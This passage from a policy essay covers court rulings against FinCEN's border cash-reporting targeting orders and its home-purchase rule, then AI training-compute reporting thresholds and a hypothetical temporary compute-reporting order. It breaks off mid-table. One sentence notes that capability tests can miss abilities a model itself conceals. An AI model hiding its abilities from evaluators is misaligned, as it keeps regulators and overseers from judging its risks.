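| Fifth Circuit (Texas Association) | Heard argument 3 November 2025 | No known ruling |

These are all preliminary rulings. A federal court can suspend a government action before the case ends if the challengers will probably win, would otherwise suffer harm that a later payment couldn't repair, and are favored by fairness and the public interest. The Institute for Justice said the order was "declared illegal" in the Ninth Circuit, but the court found only that it was probably illegal.

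The first ruling came three days before the order took effect, when Judge Fred Biery in San Antonio exempted the association's ten member businesses. He said that other businesses could not join the association to escape the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, the association had also argued that the order unfairly burdened businesses in mostly Hispanic communities. Biery did not rely on that claim in the May injunction.

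Because that injunction protected only the businesses that sued, two other businesses brought their own case in El Paso. One had filed about 1,600 reports in a month, compared with 123 in the previous year, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network*. They asked to represent every covered business not already in another case, but the injunction they won in October protected only the two of them.

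### Why the courts thought the order was a rule

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions, distinguishes rules from orders. A rule sets policy for the future and normally requires notice and comment, while an order decides a particular case. For example, a fire department makes a rule when it requires every bakery to install an alarm, and issues an order when it closes one bakery after an inspection.

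Section 5326 lets the Treasury "issue an order", while Section 5313, the basis of the national $10,000 threshold, has it act "by regulation". Both sides in the California case agreed that Congress had used "order" as the Administrative Procedure Act does.

The Ninth Circuit found that FinCEN had not acted against specific businesses, decided disputed facts about them, or resolved a dispute with them. The border order covered every money services business in 30 ZIP codes, FinCEN had relied on general findings about cartels, and the government described its choices as "policy decisions".

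The government replied that the order was narrow because it covered one type of business in a few places for 180 days. The court answered that rules can also be local and temporary. Another appeals court, for example, had treated a restriction on elephant trophies from Zimbabwe as a rule. FinCEN had studied each ZIP code, but the court said an order needs findings about the businesses as well as the places where they operate.

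The government also argued that Congress had authorised orders, so anything FinCEN properly issued under section 5326 was an order. The judges called this argument circular. It would let FinCEN impose reporting on any kind of regulated business anywhere in the country, which would make the rulemaking power in section 5313 almost pointless.

In 1976 an appeals court had let the Agriculture Department demand reports from 38 livestock marketing agencies without public comment, because it was investigating their rates. The US District Court for the Southern District of California found that this precedent did not help FinCEN, because FinCEN wanted the border reports to help it find people to investigate. In Texas, the government argued that FinCEN could not issue the confidential orders Congress had allowed if it had to consult the public. Biery inferred that Congress must have meant orders sent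 to specific parties in a specific investigation.

The Houston order of 1991 fits that description. It applied to a single company, Continental Transfer Services, after an informant gave evidence against it and the IRS searched it. For six months the company had to report every transaction above $100. An appeals court later reversed two employees' convictions because the trial judge had refused their definition of "willfully".

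The courts' distinction works well for the border order but is harder to apply to other orders. Like the border order, the New York order gave its 12 companies new duties for the future, as a rule does, and didn't decide a dispute with them. The San Diego judge quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's view that a rule "has legal consequences only for the future", and by that test the Houston order would be a rule too. In practice, courts following these decisions will probably ask whether FinCEN named the businesses and had evidence about them. The New York order would probably pass, but the Los Angeles order, which covered about 2,000 businesses of ten kinds, probably would not, and neither would the home-purchase orders once they covered every title insurer.

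The San Diego judge rejected two broader challenges to FinCEN's power. The first was that the border order claimed a new power of great economic and political importance, which would require especially clear permission from Congress. The judge noted that FinCEN had used section 5326 many times since 1988, often with low thresholds, and that this order covered only 30 of the country's tens of thousands of ZIP codes. The second was that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to FinCEN. The judge found that Congress had set enough limits and upheld section 5326 itself. But the judge then read the section narrowly, and under that reading several of the orders FinCEN had issued since 1988 would be doubtful.

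### The undated memo

Even if the border order had been a proper order, the Administrative Procedure Act would still have forbidden FinCEN from making an "arbitrary" or "capricious" decision, such as one that ignores an important part of the problem. The Ninth Circuit treated the cost to businesses as important, but the published order did not mention it.

The government's only evidence that FinCEN had considered costs was the internal memo. It was dated "March XX", still showed edits, and had blank spaces for the dates of legal clearance and the director's approval. When the San Diego judge asked whether somebody might have written it afterwards to justify the order, the government's lawyer answered, "I don't know what that xx means". The appeals court refused to count the memo as a reason for the order.

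Judge Lee, who dissented, thought an appeals court should not decide for itself whether the memo came first, as his colleagues had. The trial judge had doubted the memo but had analysed it on the assumption that it did. Lee mainly objected that the shop had not proved irreparable harm. Minimum wages and safety rules also impose costs, he wrote, and courts rarely suspend them for that reason. But he accepted that the businesses "may well prevail on the merits", so none of the three judges defended the order's legality.

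FinCEN could fix this problem by preparing a dated, approved cost estimate before issuing its next order, but better documentation would not make a general rule count as an order.

### ZIP codes and cartel countermeasures

Biery found the memo inadequate even assuming that FinCEN had relied on it. In his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025), he wrote that FinCEN had described how launderers used these businesses but had not shown how common this was compared with honest transactions. He also asked why FinCEN had left out banks when, according to its own source, they faced similar risks.

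FinCEN had chosen ZIP codes partly by the number of currency transaction reports per resident, which varied widely in Texas. Businesses in one El Paso ZIP code had filed 2,414 reports for 16,425 residents, or 147 per 1,000. The Eagle Pass ZIP code had 25 reports for 56,712 residents, fewer than one per 1,000, but FinCEN included it because it had border crossings. Each factor is reasonable by itself, but if either one is enough to include a place, FinCEN could justify covering much of the border.

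Biery thought high numbers of reports near crossings had an innocent explanation, since tourists and shoppers change money there. FinCEN had no evidence that the chosen ZIP codes produced more prosecutions. At the hearing, the government conceded that it had no real information about whether FinCEN could act on the new reports or whether those already filed had revealed anything useful about cartels.

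The judge's criticism about evasion is the most relevant to targeting orders in general. He agreed with the businesses that FinCEN had not considered how cartels would respond. Cartels could use shops in the next ZIP code, go to Arizona or New Mexico, smuggle the cash or switch to cryptocurrency. A month later, Judge Leon Schydlower in El Paso made the same point about untargeted ZIP codes and added that honest customers would also leave the covered businesses.

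This was a fair criticism. The Treasury had worried about displacement since 1989, and the New York planners had put officers along the routes they expected the cash to take. The public parts of the border record contain no similar plan. Biery was less convincing when he wrote that no self-respecting cartel would launder millions in $200 increments. In New York, corrupt agents seem to have used invented customers to move hundreds of millions of dollars a year in transfers below $750.

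FinCEN closed some of these gaps when it later extended the order to Arizona, New Mexico and whole Texas counties. But each extension covered more businesses about which FinCEN had no individual evidence, which made the order look even more like a general rule. Broadening an order makes it harder to evade but probably means it needs public comment. The Texas judges faulted FinCEN for not considering ways the order could be evaded, but they did not require it to prevent them all.

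### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The businesses compared the border order to the general warrants that British officials used in colonial America, because it demanded records about nearly everyone without requiring suspicion. The government answered that the Supreme Court had rejected this argument in 1974, when it upheld the $10,000 reporting requirement. The government also argued that, under a 1976 ruling, customers had no constitutional protection for information they had given to a bank.

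Biery found that both cases differed from this one. He wrote that the 1974 decision concerned "abnormally large transactions in currency", while the border order covered everyday ones. The order also applied only to certain businesses in certain places. As for the customers, the Supreme Court had refused in 2018 to apply the 1976 ruling automatically to mobile phone location records, and Biery refused to extend it to $200 transactions. He concluded that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment.

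This is the least secure of the three claims. Biery was the first of these judges to accept it. The San Diego judge and the Ninth Circuit declined to decide it because the businesses were already likely to win on other grounds. A money transfer is also much less revealing than a record of everywhere a person has been.

If higher courts adopt Biery's reasoning, the size of an ordinary transaction will matter a great deal. New York's $750 threshold was more than twice the average remittance, so the order covered transfers that were at least unusual. The later border orders, with a threshold of $1,000, also exclude most remittances. The reasoning could eventually undermine the national $10,000 threshold too, because inflation makes transactions of that size less unusual every year.

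### Where the border cases stand

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, heard the association's case in November 2025. Its judges seemed inclined to keep blocking the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025). Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested that the choice of places was "random", since FinCEN had left out ZIP codes five minutes away. The court had not ruled by early September 2026 and appears not to have ruled since. The Valuta appeal is on hold until the court decides this case.

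The government doesn't appear to have won a rehearing in the Ninth Circuit. It has had less reason to want one since September, when FinCEN removed California and Arizona, both in that circuit, from the order. The law firm McDermott noted in *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) that the decision is binding in the circuit, and thought the reasoning could extend to any kind of business that a targeting order covers.

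No court has fully examined the $1,000 threshold. The Valuta judge came closest when, after FinCEN replaced the $200 order, he asked both sides whether the case was moot, then renewed the injunction and adopted Biery's reasoning about the original order. In the Ninth Circuit, the government insisted that only the first order was under review. No court appears to have ruled on the Minnesota order either, although it covers all banks and money transmitters in two counties, with some exemptions, and so has the same basic weakness.

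Appeals are too slow to control an order that lasts 180 days. The $200 order expired ten months before the Ninth Circuit ruled on it. The businesses got relief in time only because trial judges acted within days or weeks, and because FinCEN exempted businesses with injunctions from later versions of the order.

The courts also disagreed about how many businesses to protect. In 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block government policies for people who have not sued. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not affect their separate power to suspend an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act. The San Diego judge could therefore protect every covered business in the district, and had limited the protection to that district so that other courts could consider the order too. Biery, ruling before the Supreme Court's decision, had protected only the businesses in his case.

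### The national rule on home purchases

FinCEN had proposed the home-purchase rule and taken public comments before adopting it in 2024, so it could not lose the case for failing to consult the public. The rule required a report whenever a company or trust bought a home anywhere in the country without a loan from a lender with anti-money-laundering duties. Unlike the temporary orders, it had no minimum price. The closing agent or another professional involved in the sale had to report the buyer, its beneficial owners and details of the payment.

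FinCEN postponed the rule's start from December 2025 to 1 March 2026. On 19 March the judge in *Flowers Title v. Bessent*, a case brought by a Texas title company, annulled the rule. Businesses had until at least the end of the month after a sale to report it, so the rule ended before any report was due.

A federal court in Florida upheld the rule, but the Texas ruling annulled it nationwide. In May the government appealed the Texas ruling to the Fifth Circuit, which also has the border case. Its August brief argued that the Texas judge had misinterpreted the law. No decision appears to have followed, so nobody currently has to file these reports.

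### Can a whole class of purchases be suspicious?

The Bank Secrecy Act lets the Treasury require financial institutions to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". Normally someone at the institution decides whether a transaction is suspicious. In its rule, FinCEN made that decision in advance for every covered purchase. A closing agent would have had to report a family company's purchase of a holiday home even if the agent had known the family for 20 years.

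There is a reasonable case for doing this. A closing agent sees one sale at a time, while FinCEN can see patterns across thousands of sales. The agent may also prefer not to ask questions, because a cancelled sale would lose them the fee. A purchase that hides the owner and involves no lender has two features launderers want. The statute also does not specify who must be suspicious.

"Suspicious" ordinarily means that something about a transaction suggests wrongdoing, and many people have lawful reasons to buy through a company. FinCEN's evidence, such as the share of buyers already named in suspicious activity reports, didn't show that most of these purchases were suspicious. The Texas judge found that evidence too vague to justify treating all of them as suspicious.

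FinCEN's reading also has no obvious limit. If a class of transactions can be suspicious because criminals use it more than others do, FinCEN could probably call large cash deposits suspicious too, and Congress would hardly have needed to give it a separate power to set cash thresholds. The Ninth Circuit made a similar objection to FinCEN's reading of "order". The Florida ruling shows that judges can reasonably disagree, but the Texas judge's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "suspicious".

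Section 5326 requires only "reasonable grounds" for concluding that more reporting is necessary, and does not mention suspicious transactions. FinCEN could therefore collect buyers' names through temporary orders for ten years, then lose in court when it used a different power to make the reporting duty permanent. If the Fifth Circuit upholds the Texas judge and also adopts the Ninth Circuit's view of temporary orders, FinCEN will have trouble going back to orders that cover every title insurer.

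### What FinCEN can still do

FinCEN's legal position is strongest when it names the businesses and has evidence about each one, as the Treasury did in Houston. The New York order is a more useful model because it covered a whole group of specialist companies after years of investigation, though a court might still ask what evidence the Treasury had about their 1,600 agents. A short term does not make up for missing evidence. The courts did not count the 180-day limit in FinCEN's favor when deciding whether it had issued a rule, and they did not say that a shorter period would have helped.

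FinCEN must have its reasons for an order before issuing it. To build a careful record after these rulings, it would estimate how many reports businesses will file and what they will cost, compare the threshold with the size of honest transactions, explain why the order stops at a particular street or county line, and say where the money is likely to go next. It should also be able to say who will use the reports. The New York planners had worked out much of this beforehand.

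FinCEN can cover every business of a kind in an area by making a local, temporary rule after public comment. Section 5313 lets it set cash thresholds by regulation, and the Ninth Circuit confirmed that rules can be limited by place and time. But public comment would delay the rule, and launderers would learn of the plan months before it took effect. The Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip public comment for good cause, but FinCEN would need a convincing reason why it couldn't wait. Section 5313 also covers only cash and similar instruments, so FinCEN would need a different power to cover the wire transfers in the Minnesota order.

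FinCEN also has tools that require no new rule. The Law360 article *9th Circ. Rule Block Unlikely To Defer FinCEN Cartel Focus* listed targeted requests for information from financial institutions, special measures against particular money-laundering risks, and closer attention to suspicious activity reports near the border. These tools suit an investigator who already has a name or pattern to look for, but they are less useful for counting the unknown customers sending money through an area.

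Outside the Ninth Circuit, FinCEN can keep issuing broad orders and defend them in court, as it is doing in Texas and New Mexico. If it loses there too, it may need a new statute to impose broad duties quickly. Congress could state that section 5326 covers every business of a given type in an area and exempt such orders from public comment. It could also require reports on home purchases by companies and trusts, whether or not the purchases look suspicious. But a statute would not settle the Fourth Amendment claim, so a threshold low enough to cover most everyday transactions could still be challenged.

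## Fixed reporting triggers for computing power, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 several governments have set thresholds for AI developers that resemble the $10,000 cash threshold but are measured in computing power instead of dollars. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, depending on the law, has extra duties, usually including reporting. The US federal version lasted less than 15 months. The European Union and California have thresholds in force, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These thresholds stay fixed until somebody amends them, which in California takes an act of the legislature.

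### Why regulators count operations

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, gave the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can carry out about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would take about a year to carry out 10²⁶ operations. A developer has to plan a run of that size, so it knows before training starts whether it will cross the threshold.

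Regulators would rather know what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that developers often learn this only after training or even releasing it. Until then, compute is a rough guide, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Companies that rent out chips can also check how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works.

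Compute thresholds produce few reports, at least at first. Only a few companies could afford the largest training runs in 2025, and they did one or two a year. Like a currency transaction report, a compute report doesn't depend on anyone noticing something suspicious.

### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Applies above | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
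| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish safety documents, report incidents | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Publish safety protocols, register, report incidents | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10²⁶ | Publish safety documents, report incidents; audits for the bigger spenders | Bill in Congress |

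President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to an automatic report. Companies had to tell the government about any planned or ongoing training that would use more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report computing clusters above a certain speed, even if they weren't training a model on them. By July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above the training threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reports just as models were starting to cross that threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that training Grok-3, which xAI released the next month, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

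In January 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. It doesn't appear to have adopted the rule. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule of January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define "controlled models", according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The department abandoned the framework that May.

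The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed the threshold as still in force in September.

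California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Any developer above the compute threshold has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. But no developer has to file a report just because a training run crossed the threshold. The threshold mainly determines which companies have duties, much as the Bank Secrecy Act's list of financial institutions does.

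New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. Legislators removed the cost test and the distillation provision in March 2026 and adopted California's revenue threshold, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois has also enacted a frontier model law, SB 315, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

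Congress has not passed a federal replacement. Representatives of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with the same 10²⁶ threshold and heavier duties for companies whose AI spending over three years reaches $1 billion or $10 billion. House committees approved it and other AI bills, but by mid-September none had received a floor vote (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

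### Why a fixed number ages

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep training larger ones, much as the $10,000 cash threshold covers more transactions every year. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, or tenfold roughly every 20 months. But better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a model below the threshold can eventually do what worried legislators. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

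The number of models above a fixed threshold can rise quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the European market whose developer had reported crossing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and of a few others that had probably crossed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and could not rule out another 22. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

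Far fewer models had crossed 10²⁶ operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that analysts knew of only a few. No comparable count seems to exist for late 2026, but the number has probably grown a lot. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year after Grok-3, they would now exceed 5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than 50 times California's threshold.

These counts are uncertain because many developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI often infers it from a model's test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so even specialists couldn't tell whether that model exceeded California's threshold. To apply the threshold, a regulator needs records from the developer or the company that supplied the chips.

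Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶. California and the EU count the operations used for fine-tuning, but this may not help much because, when Heim and Koessler were writing, fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as many operations as the main run. The largest ordinary case they knew of took 14 percent, which would bring the total in this example to only 2.3 × 10²⁵. Counting fine-tuning matters more if developers devote a larger share of their compute to it.

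Using more compute when a model runs can have a similar effect. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might match one trained with 10²⁶ this way. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed counts this computing.

Distillation is also a problem because the smaller model benefits from the larger model's training, which the threshold does not count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warned that developers could get comparable capabilities this way while staying below the threshold. New York's original law covered distilled models regardless of their training compute, so removing that provision made the law easier to avoid.

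A developer could also split a training run among several providers or places, much as a courier splits cash among shops (structuring). California's law deals with part of this problem by putting the duty on the developer, which knows the total. A rule for cloud companies would be less effective against splitting, because each company sees only the computing it supplies.

### Proposals to let the threshold move

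*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies selling computing power check the identity of customers above a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim wanted a "dynamic threshold" that would keep up with the most advanced models without burdening other customers. Their plan is closer to financial regulation than most AI laws are, because it relies on businesses with many customers to identify the few who need attention.

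The plan would be harder to apply to customers who use a model than to those who train one. Training a large model usually involves a big, identifiable customer who rents chips for a long time. A company running a finished model may receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes much more on users' privacy, an objection also raised against the $200 border order.

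Heim and Koessler described two ways to move a training threshold. A regulator could revise a fixed number, or the law could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of its size. A tenth of the largest run on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Only six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate reached that level, so a moving threshold would have kept the number of covered models fairly small. But a developer might not know what threshold applied until a competitor disclosed its largest run, and a smaller model could stop being covered without becoming any safer.

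It is also unclear whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. A regulator might raise it after finding that the covered models were less dangerous than feared, or to avoid burdening start-ups and universities as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler thought the US government should consider a change at least every couple of months. FinCEN has never kept up that pace for long when revising a targeting order.

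Several laws and bills have included some way of adjusting the number:

- Biden's order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly.
- The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.
- California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute thresholds after 2027, but not the dollar thresholds, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.
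- An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A state department will instead recommend changes to the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027.
- The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official increase the thresholds after public comment, but its summary does not mention a power to lower them (Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

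FinCEN can quickly lower a reporting threshold in a particular area, while the official under the FRONTIER Act could only raise the threshold, through a slow process and for everyone. In an emergency, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a dangerous model for 45 days, or for 90 days after making a formal finding. Renewing the longer order would require a new finding. These temporary orders resemble those under section 5326, but they would restrict a model rather than collect information from more companies.

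### The case against counting compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recounts the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds will probably fail. A small model that specialises in biology could be more dangerous than a much larger chatbot. Heim and Koessler noted that specialised biological tools generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, but Heim and Koessler weren't sure this made sense, since data quality matters more for such tools and many more developers could afford to build them.

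Experts who want compute limits also disagree about the right numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which specified thresholds. Their thresholds for licensing or monitoring training ranged from 10²² to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 1,000, and their thresholds for banning it ranged from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls it a "very imperfect proxy" that is suitable for a first filter. One alternative, testing a model's abilities, comes later, costs more and can miss abilities that a developer or the model itself conceals. Another, counting users, is possible only after release and would miss a powerful model that a company kept for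 its own use.

This is a good answer when the threshold only triggers a report. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer loses some time on paperwork and the regulator can decide to do nothing more. The $10,000 cash threshold is a poor measure of criminality too, but it still gives investigators records they can search. The answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the regulator may never hear of them. If the threshold were lowered for everyone, the regulator would learn of more of these models but would also receive many more reports from developers who pose little risk.

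## How a temporary, targeted compute trigger could work

Nobody appears to have proposed a geographic targeting order for computing power. Several authors have borrowed other ideas from financial regulation, and some want thresholds that regulators can adjust, but none proposes lowering a threshold for a chosen group of businesses until a set date. The design below is therefore based on the record of the financial orders, and no government has tried it.

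Egan and Heim came closest to proposing a temporary, targeted trigger. They wanted the government to review their threshold for cloud customers regularly, and they expected some developers to respond with structuring. But their threshold would apply to every customer until the next review. The comparison with cash reporting goes back at least to the planning of Biden's executive order, when Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers* likened planned reporting of large purchases of computing power to the $10,000 rule.

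*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that regulators need the power to revise compute thresholds quickly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, so that requirements on AI companies tighten when capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows. It also argues that developers would find it harder to time their releases around a threshold that moves. A targeting order should have a similar effect, because a developer who has spent months planning a training run to stay just under a threshold can't easily shrink it when the threshold drops.

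The Commerce Department has twice drafted rules that target particular places. Its unadopted 2024 cloud rule had a section on special measures for certain foreign jurisdictions or persons and another on reporting large training runs, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework sorted countries into tiers and had an adjustable compute threshold for models (AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025)).

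### Translating the settings

| Setting | In the financial orders | For computing power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | ZIP codes, counties, cities | Data-centre region, or the country where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters |
| Business | Remittance shops, title insurers | A class of provider, such as large clouds, specialist chip-rental companies or resellers |
| Transaction | Cash transfers, home purchases | Training, fine-tuning or running a finished model |
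| Destination | Colombia, the Dominican Republic | The end user, or a purpose such as training on biological data |
| Threshold | Dollars | Operations, calculated from chip-hours |
| Duration | Up to 180 days | Up to 180 days, but counting use from before the order |
| Filing speed | Usually 15 or 30 days after the transaction | A few days after the customer signs a contract or crosses the threshold |
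| Secrecy | Mostly public | Public or confidential |

Location is the hardest part of a geographic targeting order to adapt to computing power. Targeting a region's data centres makes sense if the agency suspects the operators of particular sites. If it suspects a group of customers, it should target them by nationality, because they can rent chips anywhere.

The Commerce Department now does this in its export controls. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule takes into account the customer's ultimate parent company and counts linked data centres together. BIS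 (2026), the department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

The rule requires permission rather than a report and has no expiry date, but its threshold is a useful reference point. The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of combined chip speed (about 760 Nvidia H100 chips). The threshold is based on how much hardware a customer can use at once, so a provider can check it on the first day. A threshold based on total operations takes longer to cross, but it is closer to what regulators want to know about a model.

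Filing speed matters more for computing than for cash. By the time a remittance shop reports a transfer, the money has usually gone. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so a report filed within days could reach the agency before the model is finished.

Secrecy could also work better than it did for home purchases in 2018, when title agents had to question buyers. A cloud provider can calculate a customer's use from billing records without asking the customer, although it would still need to ask for any owners' names it had not already collected. If the agency suspected a leak, it could look for customers who stopped just short of the threshold. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) applies this idea to a bank's confidential alert thresholds, since a launderer who knew one would keep transactions just below it. With only a handful of large customers, though, finding one or two just below the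 threshold would be weak evidence of a leak.

### A 180-day order in numbers

Suppose the United States permanently required cloud providers to report any customer who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An agency then learns that several developers of hacking tools are training smaller models on rented clusters under other companies' names. It issues this invented order:

> From 1 February to 30 July 2027, every company that rents out clusters of 1,000 or more linked AI chips must report each customer that uses them, or contracts to use them, for more than 10²⁵ operations of training. The company must add up the customer's use across all the company's data centres, including use in the 90 days before the order began. Within five days, it must report the names of the customer and its beneficial owners, the type and location of the chips, and the dates of use.

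A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so 10²⁵ operations take about 6.9 million chip-hours. That speed is a reasonable estimate for an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Its later Blackwell chips can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| | Permanent trigger, 10²⁶ | Temporary trigger, 10²⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second | 69 million | 6.9 million |
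| Chip-hours at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 28 million | 2.8 million |
| H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Rent at an assumed $2 per H100-hour | $139 million | $14 million |

The order should set its threshold in operations and give a conversion rate for each chip. If it set the threshold at 6.9 million chip-hours instead, a customer using Blackwell chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations before the provider had to report it.

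Customers would rarely cross even the lower threshold by accident. Egan and Heim pointed out that a customer spending tens of millions of dollars usually has to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows about the order in advance. For customers who buy more computing power as they go, they suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which here would be about 3.5 million and 5.6 million H100-hours.

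The 180-day limit causes a problem for computing power that it doesn't cause for cash transfers, because a training run can take months to reach the threshold. A customer with 3,200 H100s takes 90 days. If the customer started on day 100 of an order that counted only past use, the order would expire when the run had reached about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the provider would file no report. The invented order avoids this by also counting computing power that the customer has contracted to use. Its 90-day look-back keeps it from missing runs that began before February.

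### How many customers would report

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts that the number of models above 10²⁵ operations will rise from 77 to 117 during 2027, and the number above 10²⁶ from 24 to 47. Of the 40 new models above the lower threshold, 23 would also be above the higher one, so the order would newly cover about 17 models a year, or eight in 180 days.

Some of these developers won't be renting. Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Huawei have large clusters of their own, and they accounted for 12 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025. Excluding the same share reduces the eight to about five.

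That number could be higher for two reasons. First, public lists miss models that developers never announce. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ operations, but only 156 were notable enough for the dataset behind its forecasts. The gap should be smaller for larger models, which attract more attention. Second, experiments add to a customer's total. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing power as the final training run, so a customer could reach 10²⁵ operations while developing a model whose final run took only 2.5 × 10²⁴.

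A reasonable guess is that the order would add five to 20 customers. They would generate far fewer reports than a single business could file in a month under the border order.

The guess depends on counting only training. A company that keeps 1,600 H100s busy answering users' questions for 180 days also uses 6.9 million chip-hours. If the order counted all use, it could cover hundreds of customers, though no provider seems to publish figures that would confirm this. The provider must therefore distinguish training from other work without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim thought the type of cluster, how its chips are networked and the number of chip-hours would help, since these tend to differ by purpose. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could still describe it as something else.

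### Which divided runs would show up

Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly more than the permanent trigger, and wants to avoid a report.

| How the developer gets the computing power | Amount in each part | Visible under the permanent trigger? | Visible under the order? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rents it all from one provider | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
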